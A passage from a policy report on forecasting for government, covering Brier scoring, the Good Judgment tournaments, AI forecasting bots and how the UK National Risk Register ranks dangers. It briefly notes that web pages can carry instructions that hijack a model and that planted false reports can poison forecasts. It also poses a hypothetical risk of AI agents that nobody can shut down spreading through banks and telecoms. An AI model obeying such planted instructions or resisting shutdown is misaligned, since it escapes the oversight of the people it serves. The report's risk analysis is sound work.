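| Parliament passes an AI law | Yes | 0.70 | 0.0900 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| A chip maker loses its export licence | No | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| A company publishes its newest model | Yes | 0.60 | 0.1600 | 0.10 | 0.8100 |
| Brier score (mean) | | | 0.097 | | 0.272 |

Ben was closer on two of the three events, but his confident mistake on the third gave him a worse score than he would have got by saying 50 per cent every time. Some studies also add the error on "it will not happen", which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question and makes 2 the worst possible score.

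Forecasters cannot improve their expected score by exaggerating. If someone believes the probability is p but reports q, the score they should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term depends only on how uncertain the event is. The second is smallest when q equals p, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe.

Organisers can run a forecasting tournament without settling whether a unique event, such as a particular war, has a probability, because they judge forecasters over many events. The objection that such events have no probability is old, and Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) trace it to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Good forecasters also discriminate, which means they give higher probabilities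 to events that happen than to events that do not.

A forecaster's score depends on the difficulty of the questions as well as on skill. Anyone can get an excellent score by predicting dry days in the Sahara, so comparisons are fair only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

### The ACE programme and the Good Judgment Project

The largest test of these ideas was the Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme (ACE), a series of tournaments that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded from 2011 to 2015. Five teams competed on about 100 political and economic questions a year, according to the government's case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*. Every day they sent forecasts to an independent evaluator, who compared them with the simple average of a separate group's forecasts. IARPA wanted an improvement of more than 50 per cent, and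 the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Mellers, achieved more than 70 per cent.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments the team also ran on its own volunteers. The first year began with 2,246 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone, with or without seeing what others thought, to join a team of up to 25, or to trade in a prediction market. Some also received about 45 minutes of training. The more effective of two courses taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. In the second year, the researchers put the 60 best performers into five teams of 12 and called them superforecasters.

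The table gives the second-year results, halved to fit the scale from 0 to 1. It covers questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| In a team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| In a team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

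For strategic warning, the first week of a question matters most, because by the last week the answer is often clear to everyone. At the start, untrained people working alone did little better than someone who always said 50 per cent, while superforecasters had roughly half the error of those untrained people. In the first week, training improved the forecasts of people working alone by about 9 per cent but did not help teams.

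It is harder to say why the superforecasters did so well. If they had just been lucky in the first year, their results should have fallen back towards the average in the second, and they did not. But the researchers selected them, put them in teams with other strong forecasters and gave them a flattering title all at once, without leaving an equally good group to work alone for comparison. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, also report that the volunteers were above average in intelligence and political knowledge, and that both traits predicted accuracy, as did open-mindedness.

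According to the case study, new algorithms for pooling forecasts produced a further, dramatic increase in accuracy and helped surveys overtake prediction markets as the best way to collect forecasts.

### Did amateurs beat analysts with secret information?

In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius, citing a participant in the project, wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30 per cent better than the average intelligence analyst who could read intercepted messages. This became the best-known claim about superforecasting, but it goes beyond the evidence.

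The closest test is a study by the IARPA programme manager Seth Goldstein and colleagues, which compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market inside the US intelligence community on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. The project's best pooling method was 34.7 per cent more accurate than the market. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, defend that result. But they concede that the winning pool mixed superforecasters with regular forecasters, that nobody has data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts, and that imprecise wording on the company's website added to the confusion. Fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius wrote his column, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler do not know what his figure was based on.

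The pooling method probably explains much of the gap between Good Judgment's forecasters and the intelligence analysts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review for the consultancy Arb Research, reports that the two groups did about equally well when both used prediction markets. The plain average of the Good Judgment forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. The researchers had also picked the winning method after the fact, although several others came within 2 per cent of it. One reader of the review added that intelligence analysts specialise, so the market may have included forecasts from analysts outside their field, such as an expert on the Horn of Africa forecasting the price of the rouble.

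Still, amateurs who read the news did about as well as professionals with access to secret information when both used prediction markets. The secret information seems to have added less than one would expect on questions of this kind. An agency could start improving its forecasts by pooling its own analysts' opinions more carefully, without recruiting outsiders.

The wider claim that good forecasters beat subject experts has even less support. The Arb review found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. That study was unpublished, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3 per cent.

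### Canadian analysts and their cautious forecasts

Intelligence analysts can also forecast very well in their ordinary work. Mandel and Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts had made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had attached numbers to their judgements in internal drafts, and outside experts later established what had happened. The analysts' Brier score was 0.074, better than the 0.240 they would have scored by giving every event the same average probability. In 94 per cent of cases, the forecast was on the right side of 50 per cent.

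This does not show that the Canadians were better forecasters than the superforecasters, since the two groups answered different questions. The Canadians also chose what to write about, and the main analysis left out roughly a fifth of their numerical forecasts because the outcomes were ambiguous. When Mandel and Barnes included those forecasts with partial marks, the score rose only to 0.090. A later study by the same researchers, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 2,013 forecasts expressed in words such as "likely" and again found good results and no sign that easy topics explained them.

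The Canadian analysts' main fault was too much caution, especially on difficult and important subjects. For instance, events they gave a 75 per cent chance happened closer to 90 per cent of the time. Using a simple conversion table to make their probabilities more extreme cut the average gap between forecast probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies not to copy the table, because it would make overconfident analysts' forecasts worse. An agency would first have to record how accurate its own forecasts were.

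The ministers never saw the numbers, because the finished reports left them out. Stastny and Lehner asked experienced analysts to read 41 US intelligence reports, which expressed likelihood in words, and infer the probabilities of 99 events. On average, the intelligence community's prediction market was 11 percentage points closer to the truth than the inferred probabilities. Mandel replied in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019) that the readers' own forecasts were as accurate as the market, and that the probabilities they inferred closely followed their personal opinions. If he is right, the experiment is weaker evidence about the report writers' skill than Stastny and Lehner thought, but it also means that two ministers could read the same report and come away with different forecasts.

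### Government platforms in Britain and the United States

Britain set up its own tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. Civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies log in to forecast events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan or the retreat of Arctic sea ice, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). Cosmic Bazaar had about 2,000 forecasters by February 2023, when the American platform INFER (2023) announced that the two would compare forecasts on the same science and technology questions.

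INFER started at CSET as Foretell and then moved to the University of Maryland. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, took it over in 2024 and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In May 2025, RAND still aimed to make it the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025), but it has since closed. RAND's online archive lists 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 298 scored questions over seven seasons, but contains no explanation for the closure.

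The Economist reported in 2021 that US forecasting tournaments lacked money and mainstream acceptance despite the attention ACE had received (a forum reposted the article as *Maybe the US needs it's own 'forecasting tournament'*). No American intelligence agency was running one at the time. The ACE case study says analysts often lack training in quantitative thinking and may be reluctant to give numerical forecasts that others can score. Anonymity made it easier for them to take part.

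### Forecasts of artificial intelligence and biology

ACE and the Canadian study mostly covered politics, where the most likely outcome over the next month is often little change. Forecasts of fast-moving technology have a worse record.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a US non-profit, ran a tournament in 2022 on catastrophic risks and the technologies behind them. Participants forecast when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by 2025, and subject experts gave 8.6 per cent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. The superforecasters' Brier score on this question was about 0.95 and the experts' about 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters assigned an average probability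 of about 10 per cent to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts about 25 per cent. The same forecasters were too optimistic about the cost of green hydrogen, so they did not underestimate progress in every technology.

In the institute's 2025 study of biological risk, experts also underestimated the pace of AI progress, with more direct consequences for policy. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the experts did not expect this until after 2030. Tests by SecureBio then indicated that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level in April 2025, before the study came out. By the experts' own estimates, the risk was already five times their baseline, and a ministry that had timed its precautions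 to their forecast would have started at least five years late. However, the test consisted of written questions, so it does not show that a novice with o3 could make a virus.

The experts also thought that compulsory screening of DNA orders and stronger safeguards on AI models would together bring the risk back down to about 0.4 per cent. This may be the most useful part of their forecast for a government, and it does not depend on getting the date right.

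Forecasters may also have expected AI too soon. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the median date for the first general AI system moved from about 2031 to about 2033 during 2025. This revision is weaker evidence than the olympiad result because the question is still open, but it shows that forecasters who follow AI closely do not always revise in the same direction.

One plausible reason for the errors on benchmarks is the habit of expecting little change, which works well in politics. Good Judgment's scenario training warned people against predicting too much change. Its probability training also taught them to extrapolate trends, but forecasters must recognise that a trend is exponential to extrapolate it correctly. The Arb review suggested in March 2022, with only 40 per cent confidence, that expertise might matter more in machine learning than in politics. The results of the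 tournament later that year are consistent with this, as the experts did badly but better than the superforecasters.

### Rare events and distant dates

Forecasts of catastrophes are hard to score because catastrophes seldom happen. Suppose that 100 countries each have an independent 1 per cent chance of a certain disaster this year. Clara forecasts 1 per cent for each country and Dan forecasts 0.1 per cent. There is a 37 per cent chance that no disaster happens anywhere, in which case Dan gets the better score despite understating the risk tenfold. On average Clara scores better, but only by (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008, per country. A logarithmic scoring rule, which Mellers and colleagues also tried, penalises extreme mistakes more heavily, but it still can't show who was right until some disasters have happened.

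Organisers can instead ask about quantities that vary every year, such as the number of reported laboratory accidents. One forecaster interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* considers such questions more useful than yes-or-no questions about rare events. However, it is difficult to show that the quantity is related to the catastrophe.

Questions about the distant future resolve too late to help anyone choose between forecasters. Good Judgment's questions stayed open for 102 days on average and never longer than 418. If AI time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of about 1.8 during an average question. A forecast for 2035 spans many more doublings, and nobody can score it until then. Accuracy on short-term questions is an uncertain guide to accuracy on long-term ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants who did well on the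 early questions did not share a distinctive view of the long-term risks, so their record could not settle the disagreement between optimists and pessimists.

### From a probability to a decision

A minister needs some idea of costs, as well as a probability, to decide what to do. If a precaution costs £10 million and would prevent a loss of £500 million, it pays for itself on average when the chance of that loss is above 2 per cent. Revising the forecast from 1 per cent to 3 per cent should therefore change the decision, but revising it from 20 per cent to 60 per cent should not. Forecasters who do not know the threshold may spend most of their effort refining probabilities that would not affect the decision.

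The wording of a forecast also matters. Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, American military planners put its chance of success at about 30 per cent. The written advice to President Kennedy said only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this as encouragement, according to *Value of Precision* (2017). Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the advice, had meant "not too good" and thought readers would understand that. Perry World House's *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (2022) recommends that US intelligence use explicit percentages. British analysts use standard phrases, each tied to a rough probability range. The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* justifies this by arguing that exact numbers would look more precise than the evidence allows. A reader who knows the ranges should not repeat Kennedy's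 mistake, but the phrases are too coarse to show a change from 1 per cent to 3 per cent.

There is little evidence that tournament forecasts have changed government decisions. In its review of the platform's work, RAND (2024) lists projects on Russian disinformation in Germany, Chinese chip-making equipment and conflict in Africa. It says the forecasts would inform research and proposed policies, but it names no decision that the forecasts changed. Such a decision would be hard to spot, since officials rarely record what they would have done otherwise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes a regular review of how forecasts influenced decisions and a simple procedure for policymakers to request forecasts.

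Without such a procedure, forecasters mostly publish their numbers and hope that officials will look at them. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* calls this the analytical model and notes that it disrupts existing organisations least. The Swift Centre is a forecasting organisation that has run workshops for the Cabinet Office and the Treasury. In *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, its executive director complains that forecasters spend weeks wording a question and too little time considering whether it is the right one. The Swift Centre has tried starting from the official's side, with a competition in which entrants turned forecasts for five AI scenarios into policy advice on a four-page government template. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes the intended reader as someone with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation.

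## Using AI systems to forecast and to analyse intelligence

An official with 48 hours to make a recommendation has no time to consult a panel of superforecasters, who can take a week and charge more than $10,000. FutureSearch, a start-up that sells AI forecasts, produces one in about ten minutes for a few dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. If such forecasts are accurate, governments could use them to keep up with AI, provided that slow analysis is what has held them back.

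### How a language model makes a forecast

Most AI forecasters are general-purpose language models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, run by a program that takes them through the steps a careful person would follow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one such system, made by the company Cassi AI. The system splits the question into sub-questions, writes search queries, retrieves recent material and discards anything old or irrelevant. Several models each make a forecast, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability.

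For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subagents, which are models working on separate parts of the task, and read 16 websites. After five minutes it produced an estimate of 7 per cent. Its output gave three reasons: more than 200 viruses cause colds, few people would regularly use a nasal spray against a mild illness, and the country does not measure colds well enough to prove a halving.

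The instructions given to the model matter too. In its standard prompt, Metaculus tells its own test bots to state the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer before they give a probability. It also tells them to put extra weight on the status quo, because "the world changes slowly most of the time". Favouring the status quo may have misled human forecasters about AI progress, so a ministry that asks about AI should at least test a different instruction.

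Developers usually combine estimates by taking the median or the mean. The best open-source bot in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament used the median of forecasts from several companies' models. Its developer included Grok because Grok's forecasts correlated weakly with the others. Developers can then calibrate the system by comparing its past forecasts with outcomes and correcting any consistent bias, much as Mandel and Barnes did for the Canadian analysts.

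### Leaked answers, planted sources and shared mistakes

Developers like to test AI forecasters on past events because they can score the forecasts immediately. But the outcome may be in the model's training data, or a search may return a page updated after the event. The score then partly reflects knowledge of the outcome as well as forecasting ability. Start-ups try to prevent this by restricting their systems to snapshots of old data, and they can rerun the same questions as often as they like. After too many reruns, though, a developer may end up with settings that work only for those questions. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the public test ForecastBench avoids leaks by asking only about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. Its forecasts can't be scored until those outcomes are known.

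An adversary can also plant false reports where an agency's system will find them. Human analysts face the same trick, but an automated system may use one false report in hundreds of forecasts before anyone notices. A web page could also contain instructions that hijack the model, as CAISI showed with ChatGPT Agent. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) calls detecting hidden, poisoned or corrupted data a critical technical challenge.

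Asking the same model many times does little about mistakes that every copy makes. If n forecasts each have an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the error variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.2, averaging ten forecasts cuts the variance of the error by 72 per cent. If the correlation is 0.8, averaging ten cuts it by only 18 per cent, and averaging a thousand by 20 per cent. Copies of one model that read the same articles are likely to have highly correlated errors. Tournament organisers push the average of human forecasts away from 50 per cent, but doing this with the copies' average could make it overconfident, because the copies have no separate evidence to combine. If an intelligence agency, a ministry and an ally all consult the same model, they can repeat the same error and mistake their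 agreement for independent confirmation.

People may also rely too much on AI systems because checking their work takes so long. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, estimates that a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. A reviewer who repeated all that research would lose the time saved. Yet he also finds that AI systems sometimes misapply probability, give their own reasoning too much weight and fail to open web pages that a person could read.

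### The 2025 study of AI for strategic warning

Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy wrote their study for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy institute, and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They reviewed three years of literature, examined commercial tools, and interviewed officials, academics and people in industry. Their findings rest on expert opinion and earlier research, since they did not score any model's forecasts.

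They concluded that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. The tools they examined gave more specific forecasts only at shorter warning times. Some gave countries a risk score up to two years ahead, but policymakers already know, for example, that Niger is less stable than Denmark. Forecasts of expected events, such as elections, worked over weeks or months. Tools that predicted where something would happen, such as a troop movement, usually did so a week ahead or less.

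Wars and coups are hard to forecast partly because they are rare and the data on them are patchy. A model also cannot predict every impulsive decision, such as the Tunisian fruit seller's self-immolation, which set off the Arab Spring. Balakrishnan and colleagues saw more promise in using AI to track indicators of conflict and to work out possible consequences just after a shock, especially in regions that few analysts follow.

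They recommended a large joint programme for the United States and Britain that other allies might join. The two governments would first collect and label data consistently, then build a set of specialised models whose results analysts could compare, and eventually combine everything in one simulation. They estimated, by analogy with American military space organisations, that the data work would need 40 to 300 staff and $10–60 million a year, and the specialised models about 1,200 staff and $240–460 million a year. Human analysts would stay involved throughout.

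In one of the proposed checks, officials would ask whether a model could have predicted Pearl Harbor, the attacks of September 2001 or the Arab Spring from what analysts knew at the time. This would not work for today's language models, because their training data includes how all three turned out. The test would be fair only for a model trained on material from before the event.

### Scores against the best human forecasters

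General-purpose models with web search have improved sharply since the study, without any such data programme. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, reports in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) that in the spring superforecasters had a Brier score (lower is better) of about 0.039 on ForecastBench questions from prediction markets, against 0.059 for the best AI. By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on those questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that AI had probably reached parity.

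The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and Cassi (p = 0.41), or between the superforecasters and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). These results are compatible with parity but do not prove it. The superforecasters also made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how accurate they would have been on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to relying on the 2024 predictions for this comparison. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but the institute itself says the estimate grows less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

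A more awkward objection is that entrants see the market's price before they answer the market questions. In a forum post, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August. Of those with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. So a forecaster could have scored well by copying the price, but a ministry often needs forecasts on questions that have no market price to copy.

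Metaculus provides a better comparison, because people and bots answer the same new questions and the bots cannot see the human forecasts. Ten of its professional forecasters compete as a team against ten of the best bots. The table gives the bot team's average score per question, taken from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better.

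| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant human win? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is too large to dismiss as luck, but the best individual forecasters are still human. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Using more bots did not help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08, probably because the weaker ones lowered the average.

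On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Among hundreds of entrants, AI systems also came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, who lives in Texas, built the winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The result is weaker evidence than the team contest, because the Cup's human entrants may not be the world's best, but it shows that a small ministry or a hostile group could obtain good forecasts cheaply.

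These results cover short periods (the Cup's questions close within about four months) and a wide mix of subjects, including Tesla's deliveries and the price of oil. They do not show that AI can predict a coup, which Balakrishnan and colleagues doubted. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge in forecasts several years ahead, though nobody has tested this rigorously.

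Policy questions are harder still. A minister wants to know how much a danger would fall if the government adopted a measure. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on "if" questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions. Even an accurate answer can mislead. Cyberattacks may be more common in months when governments issue emergency orders, because governments issue them when they expect attacks. A forecaster could predict that pattern correctly without knowing whether the orders help.

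### What intelligence agencies have adopted

Official statements reveal more about what agencies want from AI than about what they use. In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ jointly commissioned a CETaS report on AI in national security decisions. When the UK government announced the report, it said that AI could find patterns and anomalies beyond human capability and help analysts make sense of complex problems. The foreword to the report, CETaS (2024), describes the risk of "drowning in data" and missing new dangers. This evidence does not show that British assessments now depend on AI.

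Some US agencies had AI tools for particular tasks by April 2025 but had not adopted them on a large scale, according to Balakrishnan and colleagues. The CIA had tried using AI to help analysts anticipate foreign leaders' decisions, and the US military had used a system called Raven Sentry to predict Taliban attacks in Afghanistan.

Adoption may have gone further since. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic has worked for the British government, though the client may not have been an intelligence agency. Public evidence from late 2026 is therefore stronger for experiments and purchases than for routine reliance on machine forecasts.

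### Can AI shorten the whole decision cycle?

AI speeds up collection and drafting, but these may be a small part of the time a government takes to respond to a danger. Suppose a government needs 120 days to put a measure into force after a sign of danger, including 30 days to collect evidence and write the assessment. If AI did that work in a day, the response would still take 91 days. If the measured capability doubles every four months, it would grow by a factor of about 1.7 during the response instead of 2.

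The other 90 days go to persuading people, reaching agreement and acting. ForecastBench and Metaculus measure accuracy, so their results don't show whether AI shortens this part. It could help, because a model's output can include reasons for its forecast. An official can also find out within minutes how the forecast would change under a different assumption, whereas an exchange with analysts might take days.

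Balakrishnan and colleagues, however, warn that policymakers who receive earlier warnings may put off acting on them and so lose the time gained. Some of the experts they consulted described middle-ranking decision-makers in defence and security as resistant to AI. Forecasts that are easy to produce could also lead to too many alarms. A system that monitored 1,000 possible crises and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of them each month would send officials 20 false alarms a month, and Betts observed long ago that leaders stop listening after repeated false warnings.

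Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen, told Hürriyet Daily News that hedge funds buy AI forecasts fastest because they can move quickly when they expect to make money. A fund can trade on a forecast the same afternoon, whereas a ministry may first need legal advice, other departments' consent and a budget. AI forecasts are therefore likely to help most where officials have already agreed what to do if a probability passes a certain level.

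### Telling a minister how far to trust the machine

A minister who reads that an attack has a 60 per cent probability also needs to know how reliable the forecasting method is. According to the foreword to the CETaS report, questions of bias, robustness and source validation apply to AI as much as to traditional sources. Balakrishnan and colleagues want developers to document each model's assumptions and limitations, and analysts to treat its output as one piece of evidence among several. They also want better ways to grade data, since inconsistent performance measures make systems hard to compare.

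British and American intelligence assessments already distinguish how likely an event is from how confident the analysts are, a distinction that also suits machine forecasts. Agreement between repeated runs is a poor measure of confidence. If five runs of one model give between 58 and 62 per cent, the narrow range shows that the model is consistent, but all five answers may rest on the same false report. An analyst could write instead: "An attack is likely, but our confidence is low. The system used 40 articles, of which 31 repeat a single official's claim, and nobody has tested it on attacks of this kind." A minister could then ask someone to check the official's claim before acting on the forecast.

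## What national risk registers count and what they leave out

Even a trustworthy forecast covers only one danger, but a government has to compare dangers because money spent on flood barriers cannot pay for vaccines. Britain compares them in its classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version called the National Risk Register. The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), appeared on 14 July. It has 95 entries, including heatwaves, terrorist attacks and the loss of satellite services, but no separate entry for an AI system that escapes human control.

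### How a danger gets onto the register

A department that wants to add a risk must support its case with evidence, such as new research or a change in what attackers can do. According to an internal guide to the method published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a cross-government steering group then asks whether the scenario has consequences that no other entry covers, whether it is much likelier than entries with similar consequences, and how it would affect planning. The group leaves out scenarios that would add little.

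The assessment therefore covers a sample of dangers, chosen so that planners can prepare for consequences that many dangers share. This helps explain the treatment of AI. If criminals use an AI model to shut down a water company, customers lose their water as they would after any other attack that shut it down, so planners may see no need to list AI-enabled attacks separately.

Official documents seem inconsistent about how far ahead the assessment looks, mostly because the method has changed. In the internal guide, which seems to predate the 2022 assessment, the test is whether a risk could occur in the next two years. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the current periods as five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts. The period for malicious acts is shorter because those threats change faster. When officials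 write "two to five years", they are combining the two periods.

Under the internal guide, a risk generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. Attacks could qualify without a probability if there was credible evidence that someone had the intent and the capability, and that Britain was vulnerable. The published methods of 2023 and 2026 mention no minimum likelihood, so the cut-off may no longer apply.

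The same guide lists other grounds on which officials could leave a risk out, including insufficient evidence to assess it. That ground matters more for AI than the cut-off does, because a new technology is most likely to lack enough evidence when it is changing fastest.

### From a scenario to a place on the matrix

A lead government department is responsible for each risk and writes a reasonable worst-case scenario for it, which describes the worst plausible form of the risk and excludes highly unlikely versions. In the scenario for a pandemic caused by an unknown germ, which the World Health Organization calls "disease X", up to half the population falls ill.

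The department then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the period. For accidents and natural hazards it uses data, models and expert judgement. For attacks it assesses the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability, and combines the three into a single percentage, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023).

Neither procedure suits a loss of control over AI. There are too few past cases to calculate a frequency, and the question of intent, which makes sense for a terrorist, is hard to answer for an AI model. The procedure for attacks works better when people misuse AI, but what they can do may change when a company releases its next model.

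The percentage becomes a score from 1 to 5:

| Score | Chance of the scenario in the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

The top band starts at only 25 per cent because the assessment deals mostly with unlikely events. The wording can still confuse readers, because the government's 2026 guide calls the 5–25 per cent band "high", while Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the register labels it "highly unlikely".

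The department scores a risk's impact on human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. The Cabinet Office combines these into a single score from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). Panels of experts from government, industry, charities and universities then challenge the figures. These panels now have independent chairs. The older internal guide lists ten expert groups, including one for cyber and one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but none for AI.

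Finally, officials plot each risk as a dot on a matrix of likelihood against impact, with lines around the dot to show uncertainty. In the older guide, a risk's position helps determine what kind of plan it gets. Risks that are both likely and severe tend to get specific plans, and moderate ones share generic plans. Officials decide case by case for risks that are severe but less likely.

### One AI scenario, two estimates

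Suppose experts are assessing the risk that AI agents nobody can shut down will spread through the systems of banks and telephone companies and disrupt both for weeks. Everyone agrees the impact would be catastrophic, but one group puts the chance over five years at 10 per cent and another puts it at 0.1 per cent. The first estimate scores 4 for likelihood and the second scores 1.

The table below compares the scenario with three entries in the 2026 register. All three have likelihoods in the 5–25 per cent band, and the table uses 10 per cent for each. It also assumes that each step up in impact means five times as much harm, roughly as in the register's scale of deaths, so a catastrophic risk counts 25 times as much as a moderate one. The official method plots likelihood and impact without multiplying them, but the table multiplies them to show how the order changes.

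| Risk | Chance | Weight for harm | Chance × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease X pandemic | 10% | 25 | 2.5 |
| Loss of drinking water | 10% | 25 | 2.5 |
| AI scenario, high estimate | 10% | 25 | 2.5 |
| Cyberattack on data infrastructure | 10% | 1 | 0.1 |
| AI scenario, low estimate | 0.1% | 25 | 0.025 |

On the high estimate, the AI scenario ties with the pandemic and the water failure, which BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) describes as the most severe risks in the register. On the low estimate, it falls below a moderate-impact attack on data centres. Experts disagree about AI by at least this much, so the uncertainty lines around the scenario's dot would stretch across four of the five columns. A minister would learn that nobody knows where the risk belongs, which is useful but doesn't help set a budget.

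Even the low estimate, a 0.1 per cent chance over five years, is about 1 in 5,000 a year, which is 20 times the old minimum. If officials left the scenario out under the old rules, lack of evidence would be a more plausible reason than low probability.

The assessment period also affects the score. An event with a 2 per cent chance each year has about a 4 per cent chance over two years, which scores 3, and nearly 10 per cent over five, which scores 4. If officials classed the AI scenario as an attack because a criminal had released the agents, it would score lower than if they classed it as an accident, even if the yearly chance and the damage were the same.

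The scales also don't distinguish between very unlikely risks or between very deadly ones. Likelihood estimates of 0.001 and 0.1 per cent get the same score, though they differ a hundredfold. On the 2023 edition's scale of deaths, the top band covers everything above 1,000, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people would score the same as one that killed two million. This matters little for floods in Britain, but a great deal for pandemics and the worst outcomes people fear from AI.

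### AI in the 2025 and 2026 registers

In 2023, the Cabinet Office said AI had implications for both chronic and acute risks. An acute risk, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, is a distinct emergency. A chronic risk does harm gradually over years, and governments usually deal with it by changing policy. The 2022 assessment had dropped chronic risks, and the government was working on a separate process for them.

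That process produced the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 risks under seven themes, including technology and cybersecurity. The analysis includes the challenges posed by AI, and the 2025 register also classed AI as a chronic risk.

In February 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis answered a parliamentary question about whether the next national register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) replied that the science department's own AI risk register included them and that the government kept all risks under review. He did not promise to add the scenarios to the national register or say how likely or serious the department thought they were.

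The July edition added seven risks, a total given in the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026). The government's guide names the additions as:

- a cyberattack on data infrastructure
- other disruption to data infrastructure
- a cyberattack on water infrastructure
- "digital resilience failure", which draws on the worldwide computer outage of July 2024
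- interference in democracy
- serious disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the gas transmission network

The press release mentions a cyberattack on police systems but not one on the criminal justice system. These are probably the same entry, since counting them separately would give eight entries.

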